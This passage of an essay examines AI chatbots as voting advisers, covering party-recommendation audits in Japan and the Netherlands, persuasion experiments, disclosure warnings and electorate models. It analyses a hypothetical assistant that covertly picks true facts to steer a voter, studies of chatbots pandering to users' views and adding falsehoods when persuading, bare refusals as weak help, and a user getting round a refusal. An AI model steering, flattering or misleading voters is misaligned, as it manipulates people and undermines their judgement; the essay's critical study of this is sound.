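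This reply is a strong argument against banning chatbots from answering, because in the example a ban would raise the number of misinformed people from 20 to 60. But the argument doesn't excuse the 20 errors if a link would have prevented most of them. A fixed threshold is a better way than a comparison to judge whether the company has taken enough care, and a company that misses the threshold should have to fix the product rather than withdraw it.

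One possible threshold is that fewer than one in 1,000 answers about when, where and how to vote contain an error that could make someone lose their vote. To establish this with 95 percent confidence, auditors would need about 3,000 answers in a row without such an error. De la Fuente and colleagues had 900 answers to ordinary questions in English. The threshold should also apply to each language separately, since a chatbot could have a good average and still regularly mislead Spanish speakers.

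An answer that expresses uncertainty and links to the right official page should pass, because a voter who follows the link will find the right date. A bare refusal should fail. Otherwise a company could meet the threshold by refusing to discuss elections, and people like Ben would be no better informed.

### Recommendations without an official answer

The question "Which party should I vote for?" has no official right answer, but auditors can still look for patterns in assistants' recommendations that would be hard to justify under any reasonable answer. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, did this in the Japanese experiment discussed earlier.

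Miyazaki and Hall built 1,100 voter profiles by combining gender, region, city or countryside, and either a left-leaning or right-leaning view on one of 12 issues or no stated view. They gave every profile to five models on each of the last seven days of the campaign (five days for one model), for a total of 36,300 requests. In each request, they listed 11 parties, told the model to search the web, and asked it to name one party on the first line.

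The advice depended mainly on policy views. A profile's gender changed the chance of a recommendation for the governing Liberal Democratic Party by at most 7 percentage points, while a single policy view could change a party's chance of being recommended by 50 to 98 points. The models recommended the Japanese Communist Party to between 0 and 7 percent of profiles with no stated policy view. Adding the view that the constitution's pacifist article should be protected raised that share by 37 to 98 points, depending on the model.

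Not every left-leaning view had this effect. Support for ending the consumption tax on food, or for admitting more foreign workers, raised the Communists' chances by at most 6 points. But most of the others sent many profiles to the Communists, although the party holds under 1 percent of lower house seats. Miyazaki and Hall checked the parties' positions using a newspaper questionnaire and manifesto summaries. On every issue where the Communists leaned left, at least one other party took the same position, most often the Social Democrats.

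If a voter cares most about the constitution and three parties agree with her, recommending any of the three is defensible. But suppose 3,000 such voters ask a chatbot, and it recommends the same party to 2,800 of them. The other two parties have an equal claim to those voters but share only 200 recommendations. An audit that graded each answer separately would pass all 3,000, because the problem appears only when the answers are added up.

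The experiment may overstate the problem for real users. The best answer was probably to name all three parties and ask what else the voter cares about, but the experiment required a single name. Real users also tend to mention more than one issue, as Ruth did with reading scores and taxes, and a second issue may break the tie.

### Open party websites and blocked newspapers

Miyazaki and Hall suggest that the models favour the Communist Party because its website is open to everyone, while major Japanese newspapers try to block the programs that collect pages for AI systems. The party's site, which includes its daily newspaper, *Akahata*, was among the most cited sources. When the researchers asked models to sort 30 web addresses into news and public relations, the models recognised the big newspapers and broadcasters almost every time but often classed the party's site as journalism, according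 to Hall (2026), in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. The paper concedes that this isn't clearly a mistake for *Akahata*, which has the masthead, signed editorials and news articles of an ordinary newspaper.

Other results from the experiment count against this explanation. In March the researchers repeated the test with web search turned off, and left-leaning profiles still went to the Communists. The effect became much weaker in two of the original models but not in the other two. Among newer models, a left-leaning view raised the party's chances by 56 points with search and 60 without it for GPT-5.4, and by 43 and 42 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Also, the two versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet they reacted most strongly to the question about the constitution.

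Open party websites could still be part of the cause if the models learned from them during training. In that case, giving chatbots access to newspapers when they answer wouldn't be enough. Hall's other suggestion looks more promising. He proposes that election commissions or nonpartisan groups publish the parties' positions in a standard form that AI systems can query. An assistant with that data could at least detect that three parties were tied.

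### Can a questionnaire be the yardstick?

Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat against two Dutch voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, which already have party positions in a standard form. According to Euronews (2025), the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament.

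The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56 percent of cases, and in over 80 percent for one chatbot (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025)). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30 percent and the alliance's at 25. With 15 parties and the same number of profiles for each, the two together should have received about 13 percent of the recommendations.

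Polls showed these parties on course to win the most seats, so the chatbots may have favoured them because they were well known. That would be a sensible way to predict how a stranger will vote, but it doesn't answer a voter who asks which party fits her views.

The authority's most damaging finding is that chatbots almost never recommended some parties, such as the Christian Democratic CDA, even when a profile matched the party's views exactly. A questionnaire is a valid standard in this case, because if a profile copies the CDA's answer to every statement, the CDA is the best match on those statements, however the designers chose them.

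Most voters agree with one party on some things and another party on others, and for them the yardstick is less reliable. Suppose a voter answers five statements. Party P matches the voter on three and takes the opposite position on two, while Party Q matches on two and is neutral on three. Under the scoring rule described earlier, with two points for a match and one when only one side is neutral, Q wins by 7 points to 6. If only exact matches count, P wins by 3 to 2. Both rules are reasonable, so a chatbot isn't necessarily wrong to recommend P when an application ranks Q first. It would be useful to check how often Kieskompas and StemWijzer give different recommendations for the same profiles. If they differ on about a fifth of them, we shouldn't expect a chatbot to match either one more than about 80 percent of the time.

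The authority says that the two applications don't give voting advice and only show which parties best fit a user's preferences. Few users will notice that distinction when they see a ranked list. The applications' advantage is that anyone can inspect their statements and scoring, so a party that thinks it has been treated unfairly can point to the statement or scoring rule it objects to.

University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that chatbots also favour certain parties when Danes ask for voting advice. Erikson's *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (2026) reports that, in a follow-up before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, the authority found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones. This is a bad sign for races like Ruth's school board election, where chatbots have even less information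 to draw on.

The Dutch authority wants companies to stop people from using chatbots for voting advice, and Brazil's electoral court banned such advice in March 2026. Erikson objects that voting advice applications mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, and that chatbots could reach others. Comparing a chatbot with StemWijzer can't show whether the chatbot helps people who would never use a voting advice application.

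### What equal treatment measures

AI developers avoid the dispute over which party is right by testing whether a model treats the two sides alike. Miyazaki and Hall cite published work of this kind by OpenAI and Anthropic. The late-2025 version of Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests on the same subject from opposite political sides, such as requests for an essay in favour of a policy and an essay against it. A second model grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge the other side's arguments, and whether the first model refused either request. OpenAI's test from the same period uses questions on each subject worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and checks the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side.

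Users' impressions are another way to measure slant. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in how popular models discussed contentious topics. Impressions matter for trust, but people can find a true statement slanted because they dislike it.

Paired requests can reveal unfairness that an accuracy test would miss. In the Japanese experiment, GPT-5 Mini declined to name a party for 21 percent of right-leaning profiles and 16 percent of left-leaning ones. It declined for 38 percent of profiles that opposed admitting more foreign workers. Declining isn't a factual error, but voters with that view were less likely to get the recommendation they had asked for.

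However, testing with pairs of left-wing and right-wing requests suits a country with two main parties. A model that recommends one left-wing party to all left-leaning voters and one right-wing party to all right-leaning voters looks balanced on such a test, even if it ignores a dozen other parties. The Dutch chatbots came close to this.

Equal treatment can also leave voters ignorant, because a test of it measures the difference between two answers, not the quality of either. Suppose a left-leaning and a right-leaning voter each ask two assistants about Measure C, and we count how many of the ten important facts each answer gets right.

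| | Left-leaning voter | Right-leaning voter | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Assistant B | 8 | 7 | 1 | 7.5 |

Assistant A is perfectly even-handed, but both voters learn more than twice as much from Assistant B, which isn't. An assistant that refused to discuss the measure with anyone would also have a gap of zero, so developers' tests count refusals separately.

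Equal treatment sometimes conflicts with accuracy. Suppose one school board candidate correctly says that reading scores rose while she ran the district's tutoring programme, and her opponent falsely says that they fell. An assistant that gives each claim one respectful sentence has treated the candidates alike. Hall complains that current models tend to repeat what candidates say about themselves without checking the candidates' records. Ruth, who told her chatbot that she cares about reading scores, would not know which claim to believe.

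## Does a better vote count if the assistant persuaded the voter into it?

An assistant could ask voters what matters to them, work out how each would vote with full information, and then show them only the facts that favour that vote. Everything it told them would be true, and they would think they were reading an ordinary summary. It might raise the number of users who vote correctly from 70 in every 100 to 80.

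Ruth is one of the extra ten. She had planned to vote against Measure C because of her tax bill. The assistant calculates that she would support the measure if she knew everything, because new pipes would save her household more in emergency repairs than they would add to its taxes. It tells her about the repairs and says that the loan comes to $4.40 per resident a year before interest. It doesn't tell her that the figure is about $7.70 with interest at 4 percent, or that the county will repay about $69 million in all. She votes yes.

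The assistant passes a standard based only on outcomes, because ten more people in every hundred voted correctly. It also passes the modest standard, since Ruth believes nothing false. But she would probably be annoyed to find out what the assistant had done.

Every summary leaves things out, but to choose the omissions for Ruth's benefit, the assistant has to know the right answer before it starts. In Lau and Redlawsk's mock campaigns, the calculated verdict differed from the voter's own about a quarter of the time. An assistant that steers by such a calculation will sometimes steer people away from what they would have chosen on reflection, and hiding the other side makes it hard for them to notice. Other people can't tell from Ruth's conversation whether the company was helping her or selling her a loan either, because the technique is the same.

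### Judging how the voter got there

A process standard would judge the conversation as well as the vote. Under a reasonable version, the assistant must make accurate claims and describe the other side fairly. The voter must be able to state and endorse her reasons, be about as sure as the evidence warrants, and be free to disagree.

The framing assistant does surprisingly well on this list. Its claims are accurate. Ruth can state her reason, which is that repairs would cost her more than the loan, and she might well endorse it after seeing everything else. But she hasn't had a fair account of the other side. She is also less free to disagree than she seems, because she can't dispute an omission she doesn't know about.

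Ruth is also too sure. Suppose 20 considerations bear on a ballot measure. If the measure is good, 14 favour it and 6 count against it, and if it is bad, the numbers are reversed. Ruth starts out thinking the two are equally likely, then reads four considerations, all favourable. If the assistant drew them at random, four favourable ones are about 67 times as likely for a good measure as for a bad one, so she should now be nearly 99 percent sure that the measure is good. If the assistant picked them because they were favourable, it could have found four in either case, so she should be no surer than before. How sure she should be therefore depends on how the assistant chose the considerations, which she can't tell from reading them.

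Hewitt and colleagues say a process standard should address the worries that AI influence will favour one political side, lose touch with the truth, and undermine people's ability to form their own views. They call their comparison with deliberative polls a procedural benchmark, but it measures the direction in which opinions move, so an assistant that secretly steered people in the same direction as the polls would score well.

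A more direct test would be to tell voters afterwards what the assistant left out and why, and ask whether they stand by their vote. This extends Lau and Redlawsk's briefing-book test by disclosing the assistant's method as well as the facts. If Ruth stands by her yes vote, it was a good vote for her, whatever she thinks of the assistant.

### Facts do the persuading

In the largest experiments so far, chatbots persuaded people mostly with facts. This makes an auditor's job harder than it would be if chatbots informed people with facts and persuaded them by other means.

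In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Afterwards they asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. In the United States, people who had talked to the chatbot for Kamala Harris were 3 percentage points more likely to choose her than people who had talked to the one for Donald Trump. The effect in Trump's favour was about 2 points. In Canada and Poland the effects were 6 to 10 points.

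Vargiu and Nai's (2025) commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, reports that about a third of the chatbots' effect on candidate preference remained a month later. It also describes a trial on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, in which opinions moved by more than ten points on a 100-point scale. Measure C is more like that vote than like a presidential race, since there is no party label or familiar candidate to keep people's opinions stable.

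The same method moved people towards Harris and towards Trump. Only one of the two can be the correct choice for a given voter, so a method that works equally well for both doesn't help identify which.

In Canada, the chatbot arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised his share of intended votes by about 7 points when it could use facts and evidence, and by 2.5 points when it was instructed not to. For the Liberal leader and both Polish candidates, that instruction made no statistically significant difference to intended votes.

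Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They tried eight sets of instructions for persuading people, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each extra factual claim. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

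Asking for more facts also made the facts less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate 22.1 factual claims per conversation, 29.7 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions. So the most persuasive chatbot gave people about 15.5 true claims and 6.6 false ones, while an average one gave them 4.7 and 0.9. Someone who judged the two by the number of true facts they passed on would prefer the more persuasive one.

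The falsehoods themselves don't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced more false claims but didn't change more minds. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The false claims more likely appear because a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones.

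If so, the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may not last. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues trained in the same way, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. All the models in these experiments date from May 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well persuade with fewer falsehoods. That would address the first item on the process standard's list, but a chatbot that makes only true claims can still choose which ones to present.

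All of these chatbots were instructed to persuade, and participants in the election trials knew it, according to Nature Asia (2025). Ruth only wanted information. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to hers in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*. They had 31 models answer survey questions as voters would, and selected models that gave extreme answers on particular topics. Then 1,500 people each answered four policy questions. Before some of the questions, chosen at random, they had to spend at least three minutes using one of those models.

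Two-thirds of the messages people sent the chatbot requested information, and only 3.5 percent asked for its opinion. Even so, people were 5 percentage points more likely to give the chatbot's answer after talking to it. Those who followed politics closely shifted toward its answer as much as those who didn't.

Part of this may be ordinary learning. People with a chatbot typically spent nearly four minutes on a question, compared with about 16 seconds for people without one, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot's slant from the effect of learning about the subject. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a search engine shifted opinions about as much as a chatbot did. A comparison group that spent four minutes with a balanced guide would help separate the two effects.

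*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of history shifted readers' political opinions even when the facts were right. Deliberately biased chatbots often work by changing how they frame a topic, according to UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025), so an assistant could plausibly slant accurate information through its framing.

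In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert arguments had little effect over eight weeks of ordinary use, largely because the subject rarely came up. Ruth raised the subject herself, so her case seems closer to a smaller test by the same team. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly instructed either to be balanced or to present social media favourably. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

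An auditor therefore can't tell an informative assistant from a persuasive one just by checking that its answers are factual. The auditor also needs a list of what a fair answer would have included, like the ones de la Fuente and colleagues used.

### What warnings can do

Ruth could discount one-sided facts if she knew they were one-sided. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested how much people do this. In the study, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to conceal its aim. With no notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, support rose by 13.1 points. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points.

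People learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98 percent of them in every group realised they were talking to an AI. Yet European Union law has required chatbot providers to make this kind of disclosure since August 2026.

A general warning about AI persuasion may work as well as one that specifies which side the chatbot will argue. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. This warning cut the change in their opinions by about 46 percent. Adding which way the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference, and people's trust in AI in general hardly changed.

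Warning people that a chatbot is biased can also make them less likely to accept accurate corrections. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, 34 percent of people gave up the belief completely. Others first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. In that group, 22 percent gave up the belief, and the average change of opinion was 28 percent smaller. They also wrote more and argued more than people who had seen no warning, so they weren't just ignoring the chatbot.

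Suppose an assistant moves 60 people to a correct vote and 40 away from one, a net gain of 20. A warning that halves its influence in both directions reduces the gain to 10. If the assistant does more harm than good, the same warning halves the net harm. Putting a warning on every chatbot therefore makes sense only if most of them mislead more people than they help.

A notice that gives the assistant's actual instructions is more promising because an honest assistant's notice can differ from a slanted one's. It is only as reliable as the company that writes it, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think such notices should be binding and open to audit. It also wouldn't reveal a slant that came from training rather than from instructions. But it would stop the framing assistant from working, because the assistant couldn't tell Ruth that it was showing her one side and still expect her to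 read the result as an ordinary summary.

### When it is reasonable to take someone's word

Ruth has a friend who taught in the district for 20 years. If she asks the friend whom to choose for the school board and follows the advice, she can't give any reason for her vote that concerns the candidates themselves. That vote would fail a strict reading of the process standard, as would most votes based on a union endorsement or a party label.

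That is too strict. Ruth can state and endorse her reason, which is that her friend knows the schools and wants the same things from them as she does. She has judged the adviser instead of the candidates. With the framing assistant, she defers without knowing it. She thinks she has weighed Measure C herself, but the assistant weighed it and gave her the side it found stronger.

So deferring is acceptable if the voter knows she is doing it and has grounds for trusting the adviser, such as those in Lupia and McCubbins's model. She must also choose her own aims and defer only about the means, as in Christiano's division of labour.

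She has different reasons to trust the friend, the union and the party. She has watched her friend be right and wrong about the schools for years. She may never have met anyone from the teachers' union, but she knows what it wants. The union also makes the same endorsement to everyone, so opponents can challenge that endorsement in public. A party label is a cruder guide than either, but it changes slowly, and a rival party has a strong incentive to point out its faults.

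A chatbot is better than any of them at explaining itself. Ruth can ask it "why?" ten times without embarrassment, and it will start from the things she said she cares about. But she has little idea which way it leans politically. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that many people may not know a model's political reputation, or may choose the cheapest model regardless. The advice may also differ from what her neighbour gets, so nobody is in a position to attack it. And the company may replace the model before the next election, which would make her experience with the old one a poor guide to the new one.

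She could test the chatbot on a race she already understands. She has followed the contest for governor for months, so she can see whether the chatbot describes it fairly. If it doesn't, she has good reason not to trust it about the school board. She would learn less from a fair description than she might think, because the web has far more information about a governor than about a school board candidate.

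### An assistant that only agrees

Flattery is the opposite failure. A flattering assistant leaves everyone's vote where it was, and makes them feel better about it.

*AI Pandering* (2026) describes an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which AI programs played users with various political outlooks. It reports that the chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, even though the users never stated their ideology. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts.

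People seem to like being flattered by chatbots. According to research summarised in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), flattering chatbots endorse users' opinions almost 50 percent more than other people do, and users trust them more than chatbots that don't flatter. Ruth's trust in an assistant is therefore poor evidence that the assistant deserves it.

A standard that counts only correct votes does not detect flattery. Suppose 70 of an assistant's 100 users would have voted correctly without it, and 70 still do after it agrees with all of them. By that standard, the assistant has no effect. But if the users' average confidence rises from 70 to 90 percent, the 30 who are about to make a mistake are less likely to discover it. A process standard counts that rise in confidence as a loss of calibration.

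The evidence that chatbots flatter people is stronger than the evidence that the flattery does harm. In the trials by Luettgau and colleagues, flattery had no detectable effect on people's beliefs. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, people's opinions became slightly more spread out after they discussed policy with a chatbot, whereas deliberative polls had brought opinions closer together. The researchers suggest flattery as one possible cause, but the spread did not increase significantly more than it did among people who talked about travel.

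Building an assistant to argue with everyone wouldn't solve the problem, because it would unsettle sound opinions along with mistaken ones. In an experiment with 83 people, *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) found that 16 of the 27 who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 9 of the 29 who talked to a balanced one.

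### Hall's adviser and the case for refusing

*AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* looks for a position between an AI that reshapes people's priorities because it knows better and one that confirms whatever they already think. Hall proposes four principles for a voting adviser:

- It takes the user's values as she declares them and doesn't infer them from her background or manner.
- It checks candidates' claims against their records and other evidence.
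- It separates disputes about facts, on which it should give its view of the evidence, from disputes about values, which it should leave to her.
- It admits when it doesn't know enough, especially in local races.

The first principle rules out fitting answers to a user's apparent politics, which chatbots already do. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that after researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republicans or Democrats, it adjusted its answers to unrelated questions to fit the politics those statements implied.

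Many assistants follow a simpler policy and refuse to say whom to vote for. When Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a Florida congressional race in early 2026, it declined to recommend anyone, explained what was on the ballot, and offered to compare the parties' positions with his values. Hall thinks this improves on earlier models but isn't enough for a confused voter, because the model still doesn't check the candidates' promises.

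There is still a good case for refusing to give voting advice. Hall concedes that politics lacks the professional consensus that often anchors advice in medicine and law. He concludes that an adviser has to exercise judgement, but one could as easily conclude that a technology company should not exercise it for millions of people. His own experiment in Japan, where models from several companies recommended the same small party to left-leaning voters, shows what can go wrong. Campaigns will also try to game any system that makes recommendations. Hall expects this and relies on independent checking to stop them.

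But refusing to name a candidate doesn't make an assistant neutral. The chatbots in the study by Aldahoul and colleagues shifted opinions mostly by answering questions. An assistant that refuses still decides which facts come first, and its refusal may lead people to think it has no influence on them. Refusals are also easy to get around, as Mia Taylor found when she asked Claude for voter guides and strategic options instead.

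Both school board candidates on Ruth's ballot promise better reading scores and no new taxes. The refusing assistant reports these identical promises, so Ruth still has to guess. An adviser that follows Hall's principles looks up the scores. It finds that they rose by four points while the first candidate ran the tutoring programme, but by three points across the state, so she can take credit for one point at most. It tells Ruth that the first candidate has a slightly better record on reading and that the opponent's claim that scores fell is false. It also tells her that it can't compare the candidates on taxes, because it can't find out how either would handle the budget.

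That is much more useful, but nearly all of the benefit comes from checking the claims. An assistant could check them, tell Ruth the results and still decline to recommend anyone. That seems wiser in a race with so little evidence, and on a measure in which the company has a stake. Where the evidence is good, Ruth can more easily reject an open recommendation that gives its reasons than a slanted summary from an assistant that claims to have no opinion.

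Measure C is a harder case for Hall's adviser. Ruth said she cares about her tax bill. The measure would add $20 a year to it and save her $35 a year on her water bill. If the adviser takes her values exactly as she stated them, it should tell her to vote no. If it decides that she really cares about the total of the two bills, it is inferring her values, which violates the first principle. The refusing assistant avoids the problem if it gives her both figures, because she can do the subtraction herself.

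Hall's principles also don't require the adviser to give Ruth the best argument against its own recommendation, so the framing assistant could follow all four and still leave out the $69 million. A fifth principle should require the adviser to give her that argument.

A reader who commented on Hall's article suggests a way around the first problem. Most voters haven't worked out their priorities in detail, so an adviser should ask them questions. Here it only needs to ask Ruth whether she minds which bill the money comes from. She might reply that her house has its own well, so she doesn't get a water bill. In that case the measure would only cost her money, and if the two bills are all she cares about, the framing assistant has talked her out of a correct vote.

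## Can every voter be better informed and the electorate choose worse?

If Ruth votes against Measure C by mistake and her neighbour votes for it by mistake, the county gets the same result as if both had voted correctly. Some political scientists have concluded that an electorate can choose well even if most of its members know very little, because their mistakes cancel out.

Suppose 100,000 people vote on Measure C. Only 10,000 of them understand it, and 6,000 of those vote yes. The other 90,000 guess. If their guesses are as random as coin tosses, they split almost evenly, and chance will rarely give either side a lead of more than 600 votes. The informed voters' lead of 2,000 then decides the result.

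But suppose an alarming leaflet about taxes tips the guessers slightly, so that 52 percent of them vote no. The no side then leads by 3,600 among the guessers, and the measure fails. Even in a large electorate, errors cancel only if they fall equally on both sides.

### Simulating a fully informed electorate

The political scientist Larry Bartels tested whether they do in *Uninformed votes* (1996). He used surveys from the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, in which interviewers had rated how well informed each person seemed. For each election he fitted a model that predicts a person's vote from demographic characteristics, such as age, income, religion and region, and lets information change the effect of each one. In simplified form, the chance of voting for a given candidate is

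F(a + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ + I × (c + d₁x₁ + … + dₙxₙ))

where the x's are the person's characteristics, I is their level of information from 0 to 1, and F turns the total into a probability. The d's are the interactions. They allow information to move pensioners towards one candidate and young renters towards the other. To simulate a fully informed electorate, Bartels set I to 1 for everyone, left their other characteristics alone and added up the predicted votes.

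The same method applied to Measure C might show that renters cast 40 percent of the votes and homeowners 60 percent, and that both groups would split evenly without information. With full information, 70 percent of renters and 40 percent of homeowners would vote yes. Information would then change voters' chances of voting yes by an average of 14 points, but the groups would move in opposite directions, so the yes share would rise only from 50 to 52 percent.

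Bartels found a similar pattern in the real elections. An individual voter's chance of voting for a candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about 10 percentage points on average. *The Irrational Electorate* describes people's choices as about halfway between fully informed votes and coin tosses. Much of this error cancelled out across voters, but the popular vote still differed from the simulated fully informed vote by an average of 3 points. Incumbents did almost 5 points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democrats did almost 2 points better. In four of the six elections, the gap was large enough to be strong evidence that the errors hadn't fully cancelled.

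*Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* (2023) lists this result among the reasons for doubting that shortcuts fully make up for missing information. The evidence is less clear on which side missing information helps. Lau and colleagues estimated that Democrats would have gained votes between 1980 and 2004 if everyone had voted correctly, while Bartels's simulation suggests that they would have lost some. The two studies cover different but overlapping years, and Lau and colleagues take a voter's party and policy views as given, whereas Bartels lets information change them. An assistant could therefore move an electorate closer to one benchmark and further from the other.

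Full information didn't change the winner in any of the six elections Bartels simulated. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) points out in *The case for modelled democracy* that full information can matter more where voters have more parties to choose from. In similar simulations, it would likely have changed the outcome of one of six Canadian elections and two of six Swedish ones.

### Opinions on policy

Scott Althaus used the same approach for policy opinions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), measuring information by scores on a political quiz. According to Ahlstrom-Vij, full information changed individual opinions by an average of 12.8 points and the public's overall opinion by 6.5. About half of the individual error therefore remained in the totals, compared with about a third in Bartels's elections, possibly because presidential voters can rely on party labels. If so, ignorance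 may distort a vote on Measure C more than a vote for president.

Althaus's simulated public was less conservative than the real one on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government. It was more dovish on foreign policy, but more willing to get involved abroad. These mixed results count against the simplest suspicion about such models, that they just give everyone the opinions of a liberal graduate.

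### Are informed people different to begin with?

The simulation predicts how Ruth would vote if she resembled well-informed people of her age, income, religion and so on. But people who learn a lot about politics may also be more curious, quicker to learn or more partisan than less informed people with the same demographics. If those traits affect their votes, the simulation wrongly attributes their effect to information.

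Ahlstrom-Vij's simulation of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union shows how much one such trait can matter. It uses 1,467 survey respondents and four knowledge questions. Full information raises simulated support for Remain from 49.4 to 54.5 percent. When the model also accounts for authoritarian attitudes, such as support for stiffer prison sentences, support rises only to 51.9 percent, about half the gain.

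Ahlstrom-Vij argues for leaving authoritarian attitudes out of the main model. People may be born with a tendency towards these attitudes, but whether it develops could depend on what they learn early in life. If so, holding the attitudes constant would hide part of the effect of information. That may be right, but the simulation's fully informed Ruth would then be someone who grew up differently, rather than the Ruth who has just read about Measure C, and the actual Ruth would have less reason to accept her judgement.

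Partisanship is another likely source of bias. Studying politics takes time and rarely brings a personal benefit, so many who do it are strong partisans, and strong partisans often interpret evidence to suit their side. *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* (Gibbons 2025) discusses this problem as an objection to giving knowledgeable people more political power. In a 1988 survey described by Bartels, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 percent. Such mistakes are often most common among people who do well on general tests of political knowledge. A simulation that raises everyone's information level may therefore also make them more partisan.

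Defenders of simulations have two replies. Ahlstrom-Vij says that researchers can add a missing characteristic to the model if critics can name it, and that critics who say only that something might be missing are asking for a certainty that ordinary elections don't provide either. Gibbons argues that less-informed people have biases of their own, so the possibility of hidden bias gives us no reason to trust their judgement more.

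These are good reasons not to dismiss the simulations, but they don't show that any particular estimate is accurate. In the referendum example, adding one variable halved the effect. The estimates are better evidence that errors don't cancel out than of the size or direction of the remaining error.

Trials that randomly assign people an assistant largely avoid the problem, because those with and without it should be equally curious and equally partisan.

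### Informing real people instead

Deliberative polls involve real people rather than a simulated public. In the polls that Hewitt and colleagues used as a benchmark for chatbots, Democrats' and Republicans' average answers moved closer together.

Deliberative polls and simulations of an informed public both claim to estimate what people would think if they knew more, but the polls bring the parties closer together and the simulations move them apart. Ahlstrom-Vij accepts that better-informed people are more divided along party lines, and that a simulated informed public would be too. The results most likely differ because it matters how people become informed. Someone who has followed politics for 20 years has mostly listened to her own side, while participants in a deliberative poll have to listen to both.

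Althaus objected that a few days of good material can't give people the habits of thought or the knowledge that informed citizens build up over years. Participants may also be following their group rather than the evidence. But an assistant can't give Ruth 20 years of experience either, so a deliberative poll is a better guide than a simulation to what her assistant might achieve, though a poll gives people far more time and discussion than ten minutes with a chatbot.

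### Condorcet's jury theorem

Simulations and deliberative polls estimate what informed voters would choose, but they leave out another effect of assistants. Voters who rely on the same source tend to make the same mistakes.

The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 why that matters. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is right for everyone. Each voter has the same chance p of choosing it, p is more than one half, and the voters' errors are independent, so finding out that one voter is wrong tells us nothing about whether another is. The theorem states that a majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. For an odd number of voters n, the chance is

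P = Σ [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and each term is the chance that exactly k voters are right. With 101 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right about 99.9 percent of the time.

If the 101 voters all follow an assistant that is right 72 percent of the time, each voter's chance of being right rises by 17 points. But because they all vote the same way, the majority is right only when the assistant is, so the majority's chance of being right falls from 84 to 72 percent.

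The next table shows the less obvious effect of partial reliance, where some voters follow the assistant and the rest still vote independently, each with a 55 percent chance of being right.

| Voters following the assistant | Average voter's chance of being right | Majority's chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 101 | 55% | 84% |
| 5 of 101 | 56% | 86% |
| 10 of 101 | 57% | 83% |
| 25 of 101 | 59% | 73% |
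| 101 of 101 | 72% | 72% |

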